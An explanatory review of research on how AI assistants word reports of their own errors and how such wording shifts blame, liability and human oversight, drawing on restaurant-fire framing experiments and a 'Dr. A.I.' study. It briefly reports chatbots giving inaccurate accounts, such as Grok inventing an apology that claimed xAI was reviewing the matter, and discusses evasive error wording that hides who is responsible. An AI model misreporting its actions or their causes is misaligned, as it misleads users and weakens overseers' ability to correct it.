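# How AI assistants word their own errors, and what the wording does to human accountability

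## The question, and the ways an AI's error can be worded

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that respond to questions and requests in ordinary language. Many now also take actions, and developers call these agents. An agent with access to a company's systems can run commands, edit files and change databases. When an agent makes an error, it often writes the first report of the error itself. The wording of that report may affect whom people hold responsible, how carefully they check the agent's later work, and whether human supervision remains effective.

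Suppose an engineer at a shop asks an assistant to clear out old test data. The assistant proposes a delete command, the engineer clicks "approve", and the command runs on the live database instead of the test copy. The table of customers is gone. Each of these five reports is true:

| Report | Grammatical person | Who or what did it | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I deleted the table" | First | The assistant | None |
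| "The assistant deleted the table" | Third | The assistant | None |
| "The table was deleted" | Third | Left open | None |
| "The deletion ran on the wrong database" | Third | Left open | Wrong target |
| "The command you approved deleted the table" | Third, with a "you" inside | A command, with the user behind it | The user's approval, in part |

The AI doesn't accept blame in any of the five wordings, even "I deleted the table". If the engineer had wanted the table deleted, that sentence would be an ordinary report of a finished job. It reads as a confession only because the engineer knows the deletion was wrong. The AI would have to add something like "I made a mistake" or "that was my fault" to accept blame, and something like "I'm sorry" to express regret.

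Models also express regret without admitting error. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users object to the answers of 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. The simulated users objected to right and wrong answers alike, so keeping the claim was often correct, but apologizing while keeping it is odd. Counting apologies therefore gives the wrong number of admitted errors.

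### Two contrasts that are easy to confuse

An AI's report of its own error can vary in two independent ways. It is first-person if it contains "I" and impersonal if it doesn't, and it is agentive if it makes someone or something the doer of the action and non-agentive otherwise. "I deleted the table" is first-person and agentive. "I was connected to the wrong database" is first-person but non-agentive, because the "I" does nothing. "The assistant deleted the table" is impersonal and agentive, and "the table vanished" is impersonal and non-agentive. Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, likewise treated first-person passives and first-person agents as separate features of people's accounts of their own conduct.

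The distinction matters because experiments usually vary one contrast and hold the other constant. Comparing "I returned a wrong value" with "the system returned a wrong value" isolates the effect of the pronoun, since both sentences have a doer. Fausey and Boroditsky, in *How much for a transitive?*, instead varied whether the sentence had a doer. They described a woman's accident in the third person in both versions, wrote either that she "ignited the napkin" or that the napkin "ignited", and reported more blame after the agentive version. Neither kind of result shows what effect the other change would have.

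"The table was deleted" doesn't name a doer but implies one. Linguists call it a short passive, and they usually illustrate it by comparing "The ship was sunk" with "The ship sank". eCampusOntario's *Chapter 6*, a textbook chapter on syntax, points out that "by the pirates" can be added to the first sentence but not the second. Readers seem to register the difference even when no doer is named. *Lexical encoding of event participant information*, which used self-paced reading and eye-monitoring, traced the implied doer to the verb itself and found that readers access this information as soon as they recognise the verb. So the engineer who reads "The table was deleted" may assume that the doer was the assistant, a colleague or the software company.

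Fausey and Boroditsky say explicitly that their contrast is not between active and passive voice. Their findings therefore apply more directly to "the table vanished" than to "the table was deleted", although people who complain about evasive language in everyday life treat the two as the same evasion.

### What the studies measure

Blame is the judgement that a party did wrong and deserves criticism for it. Fausey and Boroditsky measured it on a scale from 1 ("Not at all to blame") to 7 ("Completely to blame"). Liability is a duty to pay for harm or repair it. To measure it, they told the same participants that the accident had cost a restaurant $1,500 and asked how much of that the woman should pay.

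Responsibility here means the share of an outcome that people assign to a party when a researcher asks them. The format of the question can partly determine their answer. In a later experiment, Fausey and Boroditsky had people divide 100% of the blame for an incident between two performers and chance, so every point that one received came off another. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) instead used separate ratings for a human, a language model and an agentic tool. In one set of comparisons, the mean blame ratings were about 93 for the human, 48 for the language model and 50 for the tool, or 191 in all. Separate ratings allow an AI to gain blame without anyone else losing it, which a fixed total does not. Any claim that an AI's admission takes the blame off people therefore depends on which kind of question the researchers asked.

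Whether people judge an AI and a human differently also depends on the kind of responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people, who rated human and AI agents on eight notions of responsibility. Participants gave both agents similar ratings for blame and for liability, which the survey expressed as whether the agent "should compensate those harmed". But they assigned the human more of the tasks and duties concerning the present and future, such as ensuring that somebody protects the defendant's rights.

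Accountability means being the party who must answer for an outcome, explain it and put it right. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Lima and colleagues measured part of this with the statement that the agent "should justify" its advice, and participants expected a justification from both humans and AI. The statement covers explanation but not consequences. An assistant can immediately generate an explanation of the lost table, but it has no money to compensate the shop and no job to lose.

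Vigilance is how readily a user looks for possible errors and checks them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking whether users click on an answer's sources and whether they ask follow-up questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that studies sometimes rely on self-reports instead of observing behaviour, but people who say they would double-check an answer may not do so.

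Reliance is acting on an AI's output, and it becomes overreliance when the output is wrong. Researchers usually measure overreliance by how often people accept incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs this with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. It also explains that counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough, because the count leaves out whether they were right to begin with and how the advice changed their decision.

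Oversight is the ongoing human work of reviewing, approving, interrupting and correcting AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how hard it is to measure from usage data. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. The first change alone could suggest less oversight, but Anthropic interprets the two together as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Neither figure measures how many errors people caught.

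Approval clicks are weak evidence of review. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that people who must click "OK" every few steps stop protecting anything. So the sentence "The command you approved deleted the table" can be accurate even if the engineer barely read the command.

### A warning or a shield

There are two plausible expectations about what an admission does, and they pull in different directions.

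An admission of error may work as a warning. An engineer who reads "I deleted the wrong table" knows that something is broken and that this program broke it. The sensible response is to restore a backup and read the next command more slowly. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lends this some support. It collects 395 cases of chatbot output and sorts the human-like wording in them into 19 types. One type, "self-assessment", includes both "My previous response was an error on my part" and expressions of uncertainty. The paper suggests that expressions of uncertainty could make users more aware that an answer may be wrong.

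It may also shield other parties from accountability. If the assistant appears to answer for the error, people can overlook the developer who built the model, the deployer who gave it write access to live data, and the engineer who approved the command. DeVrio and colleagues observe that apologising and taking blame may suggest that a system can be held accountable. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that it cannot, because people set an agent's objective and configure its permissions. On this account, accountability "does not migrate" to the machine, and human-like language only hides the accountability of those people. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly worry that phrases such as "the AI decided" can spread responsibility thinly among developers, deployers and operators and so weaken oversight.

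Both expectations have a weakness. An admission can make an assistant look honest, and *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which agents gained trust by taking responsibility for errors. People may check a trusted assistant less, which would defeat the purpose of the warning. DeVrio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which is that wording that concedes limits also implies that the system is a good judge of them. As for the shield, people may still keep the humans in mind. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when explaining who was responsible for an error.

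An AI's admission of error can both warn people and shield them from blame. The warning affects what people do with the program's next output, and the shield affects whom they hold to account for the last one. The engineer could inspect every command for a month and still tell the shop's owner that the AI did it. But the two effects lead to conflicting recommendations. If admissions mainly warn, assistants should make them plainly. If they mainly shield, error reports should mention the people involved and perhaps, as some critics of chatbot design argue, drop "I" altogether. Oversight suffers either way, since it needs both somebody who checks and somebody whose duty it is to check.

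### Why a machine's words have social effects

Both expectations assume that people react to an assistant's wording somewhat as they would to a person's. The classic explanation of why they might is the theory that computers are social actors, which the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people "mindlessly" applied social rules to computers, without a considered belief that the machine was a person.

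The best-known of these experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer tutored people and then praised its own performance. Participants who rated the tutor on that same machine gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical machine next door gave it 4.5, as if criticising the computer directly were rude. Each group had only ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar thinks the effect occurs when a technology is new and then wears off, but participants today may also assume that all computers share their data, and so may have been polite on both machines.

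*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* nevertheless expects the theory to hold for chatbots, which are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. Conversation is one of the most salient of those cues, according to *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care*. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the result: people perceive a mind behind fluent text much as they see faces in clouds, and knowing that the text comes from a computer may not stop them.

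It is less clear how much of this depends on the word "I". *Mirages* (2023) argues that readers can take first-person pronouns as signs of consciousness. But the tutoring computer in the politeness experiment referred to itself as "this computer" and never as "I", and the original participants were still polite to it. If that early result was sound, people would still respond socially to a computer that didn't use the pronoun.

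### Describing an error and confessing to one

Only the one who erred can say "I deleted the table", while "The assistant deleted the table" could also come from a colleague writing up the incident. Listeners treat the two differently. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) reports that people applied the rule "praise of others is more valid than praise of self" when they evaluated computers. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* summarises findings that people prefer computers that criticise themselves to computers that criticise other computers. A self-critical error message may therefore earn some goodwill that the same criticism from another program would not.

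There are good reasons to give a person's confession special weight, because people usually know what they did and have something to lose by admitting it. Both reasons are weaker for a language model. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, recounts how news outlets reported in January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. Some presented the apology as a statement from xAI, but the company had issued no such statement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and the chatbot had generated one that included an assurance that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ball also describes a copyright complaint against Google that quoted its model Gemini as having "confirmed" that a novel was in its training data, though Ball says the model had no means of determining this.

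An agent that has just deleted a table is better placed than Grok was to report the bare facts. The command and its result are usually still in the text the model is working from, so "I deleted the table" can be an accurate reading of a log. There is no such record of why it happened. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a chatbot cannot provide what an apology expresses, because it neither feels remorse nor takes responsibility. A colleague's incident report can also be wrong, but the colleague can answer questions about it and bear the consequences if it is false.

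## The restaurant fire experiments: how wording changes blame for human accidents

The clearest evidence that the wording of an incident report affects blame comes from accidents that didn't involve AI. Fausey and Boroditsky wrote two accounts of a small restaurant fire and gave them to different people. In both, a diner named Mrs. Smith stands up, her napkin lands on a candle, and the fire spreads to the tablecloth and the carpet before the staff put it out. The accounts use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and differ only in the grammar around six verbs. For example, the agentive account reads "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too", while the non-agentive one reads "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too".

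In the first study, 236 Stanford University students each read one of the accounts in a packet of unrelated surveys. Readers of the agentive account rated Mrs. Smith's blame at 4.83 on average on the seven-point scale, and readers of the non-agentive account rated it at 4.01. Readers of the agentive account also wanted her to pay more of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, an average of $935 compared with $689. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.53 for blame and 0.52 for money, which are medium-sized effects by convention. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the agentive account would blame Mrs. Smith more than a randomly chosen reader of the other account about 65% of the time.

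Readers may have charged Mrs. Smith more only because they blamed her more. To test this, Fausey and Boroditsky gave the accounts to 179 other students and added a blame rating from an "independent review panel". The panel gave her 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8, and the students decided only how much she should pay. The panel's rating affected the payment more than the grammar did. Students asked for $426 on average after the lowest rating and $974 after the highest, while the agentive account raised the average from $578 to $731, or 26%. Fausey and Boroditsky conclude that wording can affect a penalty directly, even when blame is constant. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the students didn't have to agree with the panel. Someone who had just read that Mrs. Smith "ignited the napkin" could have raised the payment because they thought the panel was too lenient.

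The students in both studies knew nothing about the fire except what they read. The third study therefore used a famous event, the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, in which a performance by Justin Timberlake and Janet Jackson ended with Jackson's breast exposed on national television. Nearly all of the 589 participants, recruited online, had already heard of the incident. They read either that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Some also watched the last six seconds of the performance, before or after reading.

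Participants gave Timberlake 38.8% of the blame after the agentive account and 30.5% after the non-agentive one. The researchers found no sign that watching the video changed the size of this effect. Participants had a fixed 100% of blame to divide, and the extra blame that Timberlake received under the agentive wording came from chance, whose share fell from 42.9% to 33.9%. Jackson's share stayed at about 27%.

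The results for money were similar. The US broadcasting regulator had tried to fine the television network CBS $550,000, and participants said how much Timberlake, Jackson and CBS should each have paid. Most of the answers were zero, probably because the question mentioned that a court had dismissed the fine. Even so, the average for Timberlake was $88,818 among participants who read the agentive account and $57,989 among those who read the other. The amounts for Jackson and CBS did not depend on the wording, which is weak evidence against the worry that naming one doer reduces the blame on the organisation behind it. The evidence is weak because CBS only broadcast the show, whereas a deployer decides what an AI agent has access to.

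### Court records and the direction of cause

Fausey and Boroditsky also searched the records of 197,745 trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Cases whose records contained "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict 76% of the time, compared with 70% for "it broke". The gap was wider between "burned it" (77%) and "it burned" (57%). In killing cases, the conviction rate was 65% when the record contained "killed" and 56% when it contained "died".

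These figures are consistent with the experiments but prove little about the effect of the words. As Fausey and Boroditsky point out, people may have used agentive language more often when the defendant was guilty. A witness who saw a man set fire to a barn will say he burned it, and the jury may convict because of what the witness saw. The figures for "killed" and "died" are especially hard to interpret, because a witness who doubts that the defendant caused a death has good reason to avoid "killed".

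People's judgements seem to affect their choice of verb. Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023), in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, showed participants an intentional, an accidental or a bystander version of an event. The participants then described what had happened, judged whether it was intentional, and decided how much the person should pay for the damage. Those who judged the event intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs, and those who used agentive verbs assigned more financial responsibility. A slanted report can't explain the link, because the participants chose the wording themselves. Judgements could also have shaped the wording used in London's courtrooms, which would produce a correlation between agentive phrases and convictions even if the wording didn't influence any juror.

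In 2008, petitioners asked a California court to change the ballot measure title "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry". The judge refused and found "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". The restaurant fire experiments test that claim better than the Old Bailey records do, because the researchers chose at random which verbs each participant read.

### Replications in English and Croatian

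Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two studies with the original materials. They reproduced both results with English-speaking residents of the United States. Among students in Croatia, who read a translation, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the amount Mrs. Smith should pay. FORRT's *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed", although both studies replicated in English. In a conference poster, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) also found that wording affected both blame and liability among undergraduates in Florida. The race of the person in the story affected the students' judgements too, but it did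 not significantly change the effect of the wording.

The restaurant fire is a single, rather odd story, in which one diner sets fire to three things in a row. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, tested 13 other accidents in Croatian, including a botched delivery, a dress ruined in the wash and a drone that hit a cyclist's bike. Each of the 462 participants judged all 13 and was randomly given an agentive or a non-agentive version of each. The penalties varied with the story and included payments and a number of days on which the culprit should do some task. Posavec also gives effect sizes for the replication and reports that Tonković and colleagues analysed answers from 532 people.

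| Study | Readers | Effect on blame (d) | Effect on the penalty (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fausey and Boroditsky, restaurant fire, English | 236 Stanford students | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Tonković and colleagues, restaurant fire, English | US adults | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Tonković and colleagues, restaurant fire, Croatian | Croatian students | 0.18 | None found |
| Posavec, 13 other accidents, Croatian | 462 people aged 18 to 30 | From −0.12 to 0.31 | None found |

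Agentive wording significantly raised blame in four of Posavec's 13 accidents. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result in 13 tests on average, so the wording probably had some effect. But only the drone result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and in four other accidents the non-agentive version drew slightly more blame. The simple average of the 13 effects is about 0.06, roughly a tenth of the effect in English. Posavec warns against pooling accidents that differ so much, but the average gives a rough idea of how little the verbs mattered overall.

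There are at least three possible reasons for the weaker results, and the data don't separate them. Croatian may differ from English, other accidents may differ from the fire, or people who judge 13 accidents in a row may think harder about each. Posavec tried to address the last possibility by always showing the same accident first, a story about a freezer that had six altered verbs, as the original fire story did. The freezer story produced no effect either. However, participants were unpaid, many dropped out, and the social media invitations had told people that the survey was about blame and punishment. Posavec suggests running all 13 stories in English next. For now, the English evidence on blame and money rests mostly on one fire and one television broadcast.

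### Why the form of a verb might matter

An agentive sentence may draw more attention to the doer. Posavec describes experiments by Fausey and others (2010) in which English and Japanese speakers watched videos of accidents and deliberate acts. Both groups remembered equally well who had acted deliberately, but English speakers, who more often describe accidents agentively, remembered better who had caused the accidents. English speakers also remembered doers better if they had read agentive sentences just before the memory test.

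Drawing attention to someone who did nothing can also lead readers to hold them responsible. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) describes an experiment by Niemi and Young (2016) in which participants read fictional reports of rape. When the victim was the grammatical subject of about 75% of the sentences, participants were more likely to hold the victim partly responsible. A sentence such as "I was connected to the wrong database" might therefore lead readers to put some of the blame on the assistant.

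Wording may also change what readers imagine. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, explain that people build a mental model of the situation as they read, and suggest that agentive sentences make Mrs. Smith more prominent in that model. Other small changes in grammar seem to have similar effects, and readers imagine more vivid motion and more reckless driving after "the car was swerving" than after "the car swerved". The replication also fits this explanation, since American readers of the agentive account rated Mrs. Smith's role in the fire as more active. Croatian readers did so in the first experiment but not in the second, where the wording also had no effect on the payment.

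Imagination explains the Super Bowl study less well, because the wording also affected people who had just watched the performance and didn't need a text to picture it. But the six-second clip doesn't show whether Timberlake meant to expose Jackson, so the text could still have influenced what they thought he intended.

Readers might also infer what the writer thinks. A writer who chose "she ignited the napkin" over "the napkin ignited" probably holds her responsible, and a reader who knows nothing else about the fire isn't making a mistake by treating that opinion as evidence. Buyruk and Boroditsky's result suggests that this inference about the writer is often correct. This explanation could also help account for the difference between languages. Flusberg and colleagues note that "The car crashed" sounds evasive in English, while some other languages commonly use similar constructions to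 describe accidents. If Croatian is one of them, its speakers would learn less from a writer's choice of verb, but Posavec knows of no data on which form Croatian speakers prefer.

Some evidence for this kind of inference comes from experiments on the word "victim". Flusberg and others showed in 2022 that calling one party in an alleged sexual assault the victim increased support for that party, whether it was the woman who made the accusation or the man she accused. Participants copied out the part of the news report that had influenced them most, and the effect was reliable only among those who copied out the victim language, as if they had taken the label to mean that this person deserved support. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, found the same pattern in five more experiments with 2,941 people. In one of them, the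 framing had an effect even though the accused man called himself the victim, a label readers might have discounted as self-serving.

The word "victim" is far more noticeable than a verb form, so these experiments support the idea only indirectly. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because its sentences differed only in grammar. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" treats boys as the standard, and it led some readers to conclude that boys are naturally better. In two experiments with 1,593 people, the participants best at working out a speaker's beliefs from such sentences were also more likely to draw that kind of conclusion. Readers can therefore pick up an opinion from sentence structure, but whether the people who read about Mrs. Smith did so is still a guess, because these sentences were about ability, not blame.

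These explanations have different implications for AI error reports. If agentive wording works by directing attention or shaping a mental picture, it should have some effect no matter who writes the report. If it works by revealing the writer's opinion, it should have less effect on readers who don't think a language model has opinions.

### When people describe their own faults

An assistant's report of its own error is more like a person's account of their own conduct than like the story of Mrs. Smith. Fausey and Boroditsky mention a real case of such an account, which Filipović (2007) had analysed. A Spanish-speaking suspect in Northern California told the police "se me cayó", roughly "to me it happened that she fell". The interpreter translated this as "I dropped her". According to Posavec, the suspect had accidentally dropped the woman while carrying her on some stairs, and the police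 officer took the English sentence as an admission of guilt.

Zhou and colleagues studied first-person accounts on a much larger scale, using 22,795 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. The comment with the most votes after 18 hours decides the verdict, which went against the poster in 40% of these posts. The researchers used software to identify who performs each verb's action and who is affected by it. Posters made up 50.2% of those acting when the verdict went against them and 48.2% when it went in their favor. They made up 23.2% of those affected when the verdict went against them and 23.8% when it went in their favor.

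Both differences are in the direction expected from the experiments, but they are tiny, and they are statistically significant mainly because there are so many posts. When Zhou and colleagues tried to predict verdicts, a model that used only the length of a post scored 0.55 out of 1, and adding information about doers and receivers raised the score to 0.56. The software also counts doers broadly. It includes the "I" in "I don't want my fiance to take care" of somebody, even though the writer is hardly admitting to anything.

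The writer was the subject of 45.8% of the passives in winning posts and 37.4% in losing ones. Zhou and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because laboratory studies had found that victims seem more responsible when they are the subject of a passive sentence. The likely reason for the result is that in a sentence such as "I was removed from the bridal party", the writer is describing what somebody else did to them. The figures therefore don't apply to sentences like "the table was deleted", which don't mention the writer.

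*The blame game* (2023), a later analysis of the same forum, reports stronger associations. The odds of blame were 1.93 times as high when posters presented themselves as doers, and 0.53 times as high when they presented themselves as acted upon. The paper also links frequent third-person pronouns to blame, and suggests readers may suspect that posters who avoid describing themselves are trying to escape blame. As with the Old Bailey records, the wording may not be the cause, because people who behaved badly may have had more actions of their own to describe. Zhou and colleagues add that some posters may choose their pronouns to look innocent, and that those who feel guilty may write differently.

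An experiment on apologies avoids that problem, and it found that agentive wording can help the person who uses it. In Wang and McGlone (2019), which Posavec summarises, participants read either an agentive or a non-agentive apology. Those who read the agentive one judged the behaviour less harmful and less intentional, and thought the person was taking more responsibility and felt more regret. An outsider who writes "she ignited the napkin" makes Mrs. Smith look worse, but Mrs. Smith might look better if she says "I ignited the napkin" when she apologises. This difference is easier to explain if readers use the wording to judge the speaker, since an agentive sentence suggests accusation when it comes from an outsider and candour when it comes from the person at fault.

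### From Mrs. Smith to an AI assistant

Readers know roughly how careful a person like Mrs. Smith should be around candles, but they have no such settled expectations of an AI agent. Researchers have therefore had to test separately whether agentive wording makes readers blame an AI agent more.

She also acts alone, whereas an engineer approved the command that deleted the customer table. Posavec's drone accident is closer to that situation because a person was operating a machine. In the non-agentive version, the drone "headed" for the cyclist and crashed into his bike, and participants blamed the operator less than when the text said he had steered it there. Posavec suggests the effect was largest in this story because the drone could be seen as the doer instead of the operator. That is an after-the-fact explanation for one accident out of 13. If it is right, "The assistant deleted the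 table" could reduce the blame on the engineer even though it is agentive with respect to the assistant. Posavec also cites two analyses of similar wording in newspaper reports of fatal road accidents (Ralph and others, 2019; Scheffels and others, 2019), which found that journalists often leave out the driver or write about "the vehicle" instead.

The cases also differ in who would pay. When students raised Mrs. Smith's share of the damage from $689 to $935, they knew she would pay it. The shop owner would have to claim compensation for the lost table from a company or a person, and the restaurant experiments can't show whether stronger language about the assistant would increase that claim, reduce it or change whom the owner claims from.

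The fire story also comes from an outside narrator with no apparent reason to protect Mrs. Smith, whereas an assistant that reports "the table vanished" is describing its own error, and the engineer knows this. Flusberg and colleagues note that people are more likely to resist a framing when the speaker has little credibility. The napkin result could therefore reverse. An engineer who reads "the table vanished" as an evasion might blame the assistant, or the company that built it, more than if the report had said "I deleted the table".

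## The "Dr. A.I." experiment: how descriptions of an AI's error divide responsibility

"Scan AI saved many lives" and "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI" may describe the same events. Linguists call the first sentence a grammatical metaphor because it treats a tool as if it acted by itself. Petersen and Almor (2025) use this example in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* and cite earlier experiments in which similar sentences led readers to assign more responsibility to radon gas and to obesity. They wanted to know whether describing a harmful AI error this way also leads readers to assign more responsibility to the AI, and less to the company behind it.

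The researchers recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina and analysed the answers of 122, after excluding those who did not finish or could not recall the story. Each student read one story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that a company called Health A.I. had released to give medical advice. The model recommended a dangerous home cure for a common cold, several people who followed the advice ended up in hospital, and one died. Their families were preparing a lawsuit against the company. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and how much experience they had with AI.

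Fifty-seven students read the agent version of the story, in which Dr. A.I. "tried to provide accurate, tailored medical advice" and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. Sixty-five read the instrument version, in which Dr. A.I. "was designed to provide" such advice and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

Petersen and Almor report that the effect of the wording on the AI's responsibility rating depended on students' experience with AI (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). Students with little experience held Dr. A.I. more responsible after the agent version than after the instrument version, and students with more experience did not. They also report that the agent version lowered the company's responsibility rating (z = −2.01, p = 0.036), more strongly among the more experienced students (z = 2.42, p = 0.015). The wording made no difference to the patients' rating. Here z is an estimated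 effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, and p is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if there were no effect.

If this is right, "The assistant deleted the table" has roughly the effect that critics of human-like language fear. It makes the company seem less responsible to all readers and the program more responsible to some of them.

### Averages that barely differ

The average ratings don't show this pattern.

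| Party | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The AI's average is almost the same in both groups, and the company's is slightly higher after the agent version, when it should be lower. Petersen and Almor acknowledge that the averages don't differ, but argue that they are not very informative here because the ratings were so uneven. They have a point, since sixteen students gave the AI a 0, twelve gave it 50 and eleven gave it 100, so an average of 49 describes few of them. (The scale evidently started at 0 in practice.) But the medians, which extreme answers hardly affect, don't differ much either. The AI's median was 50 in both groups, and the company's was 72 after the agent version and 71 after the instrument version.

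The reported effects come from a regression that uses only the order of the ratings. For each party, it estimates the effect of the wording as a + b × E, where E is the logarithm of a student's self-rated experience. The interaction, b, is how much the effect changes as E rises by one. Statisticians call a the main effect, which is misleading here because a is the effect on a student whose E is zero, not on students in general. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so that student rated their experience of AI as 1, or almost none, unless Petersen and Almor shifted the scale first, which they don't mention doing.

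For the company, a is negative and b is positive. Because the signs are opposite, the effect of the wording weakens as experience rises, and reverses if experience rises far enough. This doesn't fit the article's description, in which students at every level of experience held the company less responsible after the agent version, and the effect was stronger among more experienced students. That pattern would require a and b to have the same sign.

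The results for the AI suggest an explanation. In the model of the AI's responsibility, as in the company's, the wording term is negative (z = −1.86) and the interaction is positive. Petersen and Almor explain that inexperienced students held the AI more responsible after the agent version, so a negative term must mean a lower rating after the instrument version. If they coded the company's model the same way, inexperienced students also held the company more responsible after the agent version, and only the more experienced students held it less responsible. This would explain why the company's average is higher in the agent group, since half of the students rated their own experience at 10 or below. This is an inference from four published numbers, but anyone could check it by rerunning the model on the data, which are online.

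The reported statistics also contain a small error. A z of −2.01 corresponds to a p of about 0.044, not 0.036. A z of −2.10 would give 0.036, so somebody may have swapped two digits. Both p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the difference affects nothing else.

The small sample is a bigger problem. Petersen and Almor argue that 122 students were enough because their measure of effect size had settled at about 0.12, changing by less than 0.02 over the last fifteen participants. But that measure describes how well the whole model for the AI fits, including the effect of experience, which was much stronger (z = −3.68) than anything involving the wording. It would also tend to settle as the sample grew, because adding one student to a hundred changes little. With ratings for three parties, a p of 0.032 is also weak evidence. A standard correction for three tests would require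 about 0.017, a threshold that the interaction for the company meets but the interaction for the AI does not.

### Two stories with different facts

The stories differ in content as well as grammar. Only readers of the agent version are told that Dr. A.I. "made an error", while readers of the instrument version have to infer this from the word "dangerous". If the AI's rating rose among inexperienced students, the label "error" could have been the reason, regardless of the grammatical subject.

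The two versions also differ in the company's role. The instrument version opens with Health A.I., which "created" the model, and the advice is based on "the company's data". The agent version opens with the model, which the company merely released, and the advice is based on "what it knew". The instrument version therefore gives readers more reason to hold the company responsible, because the company built a medical adviser from its own data rather than just releasing one. Other details could have the opposite effect. An AI that "tried" to give accurate advice sounds well-meaning, and good intentions usually reduce blame.

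Both versions name the AI as the doer, even the passive "was generated by Dr A.I.", whereas in the non-agentive story about Mrs. Smith's restaurant fire the tablecloth simply "ignited". In the example of the lost customer table, Petersen and Almor's comparison would be roughly between "The assistant deleted the table" and "The table was deleted by the assistant". They did not test sentences like "the table vanished", the kind that had the clearest effect in the studies of human accidents.

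### Readers with more and less experience of AI

The most reliable finding in the experiment, which has little to do with wording, is that students with more experience of AI tended to hold Dr. A.I. less responsible. The least experienced quarter gave it an average of 59.6 for responsibility, and the most experienced quarter gave it 33.8. Experience had no such relationship with the ratings of the company or the patients.

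Petersen and Almor had predicted this from theories of anthropomorphism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Epley have both argued that treating something as an agent with goals and beliefs helps people predict it when its workings are obscure. Readers who know little about AI have no other model of it and may adopt whichever one the text suggests. Readers who know more have less need to, so experience would "inoculate" them against agentive wording. Petersen and Almor cite some support from robotics research, in which factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when they read that "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break than when they read that "UR-5" had been switched to idle mode. The same researchers could not repeat the result with technology students.

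The students also completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to see human traits in animals, machines and nature. Their scores did not help to predict how responsible they held the AI, which does not fit the theory. Petersen and Almor suggest that people can explain a particular event in human terms without holding any general belief that machines have minds. In the doctoral dissertation *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) nevertheless concludes that the risk is highest for readers who already hold anthropomorphic beliefs. Petersen also reports that agentive wording can increase an AI's perceived responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. The dissertation adds eye-tracking to the experiments on judgement, and the results show that agentive wording makes verbs normally used of living things easier to read when an AI is the subject. This suggests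 that the wording affects readers before they make any deliberate judgement.

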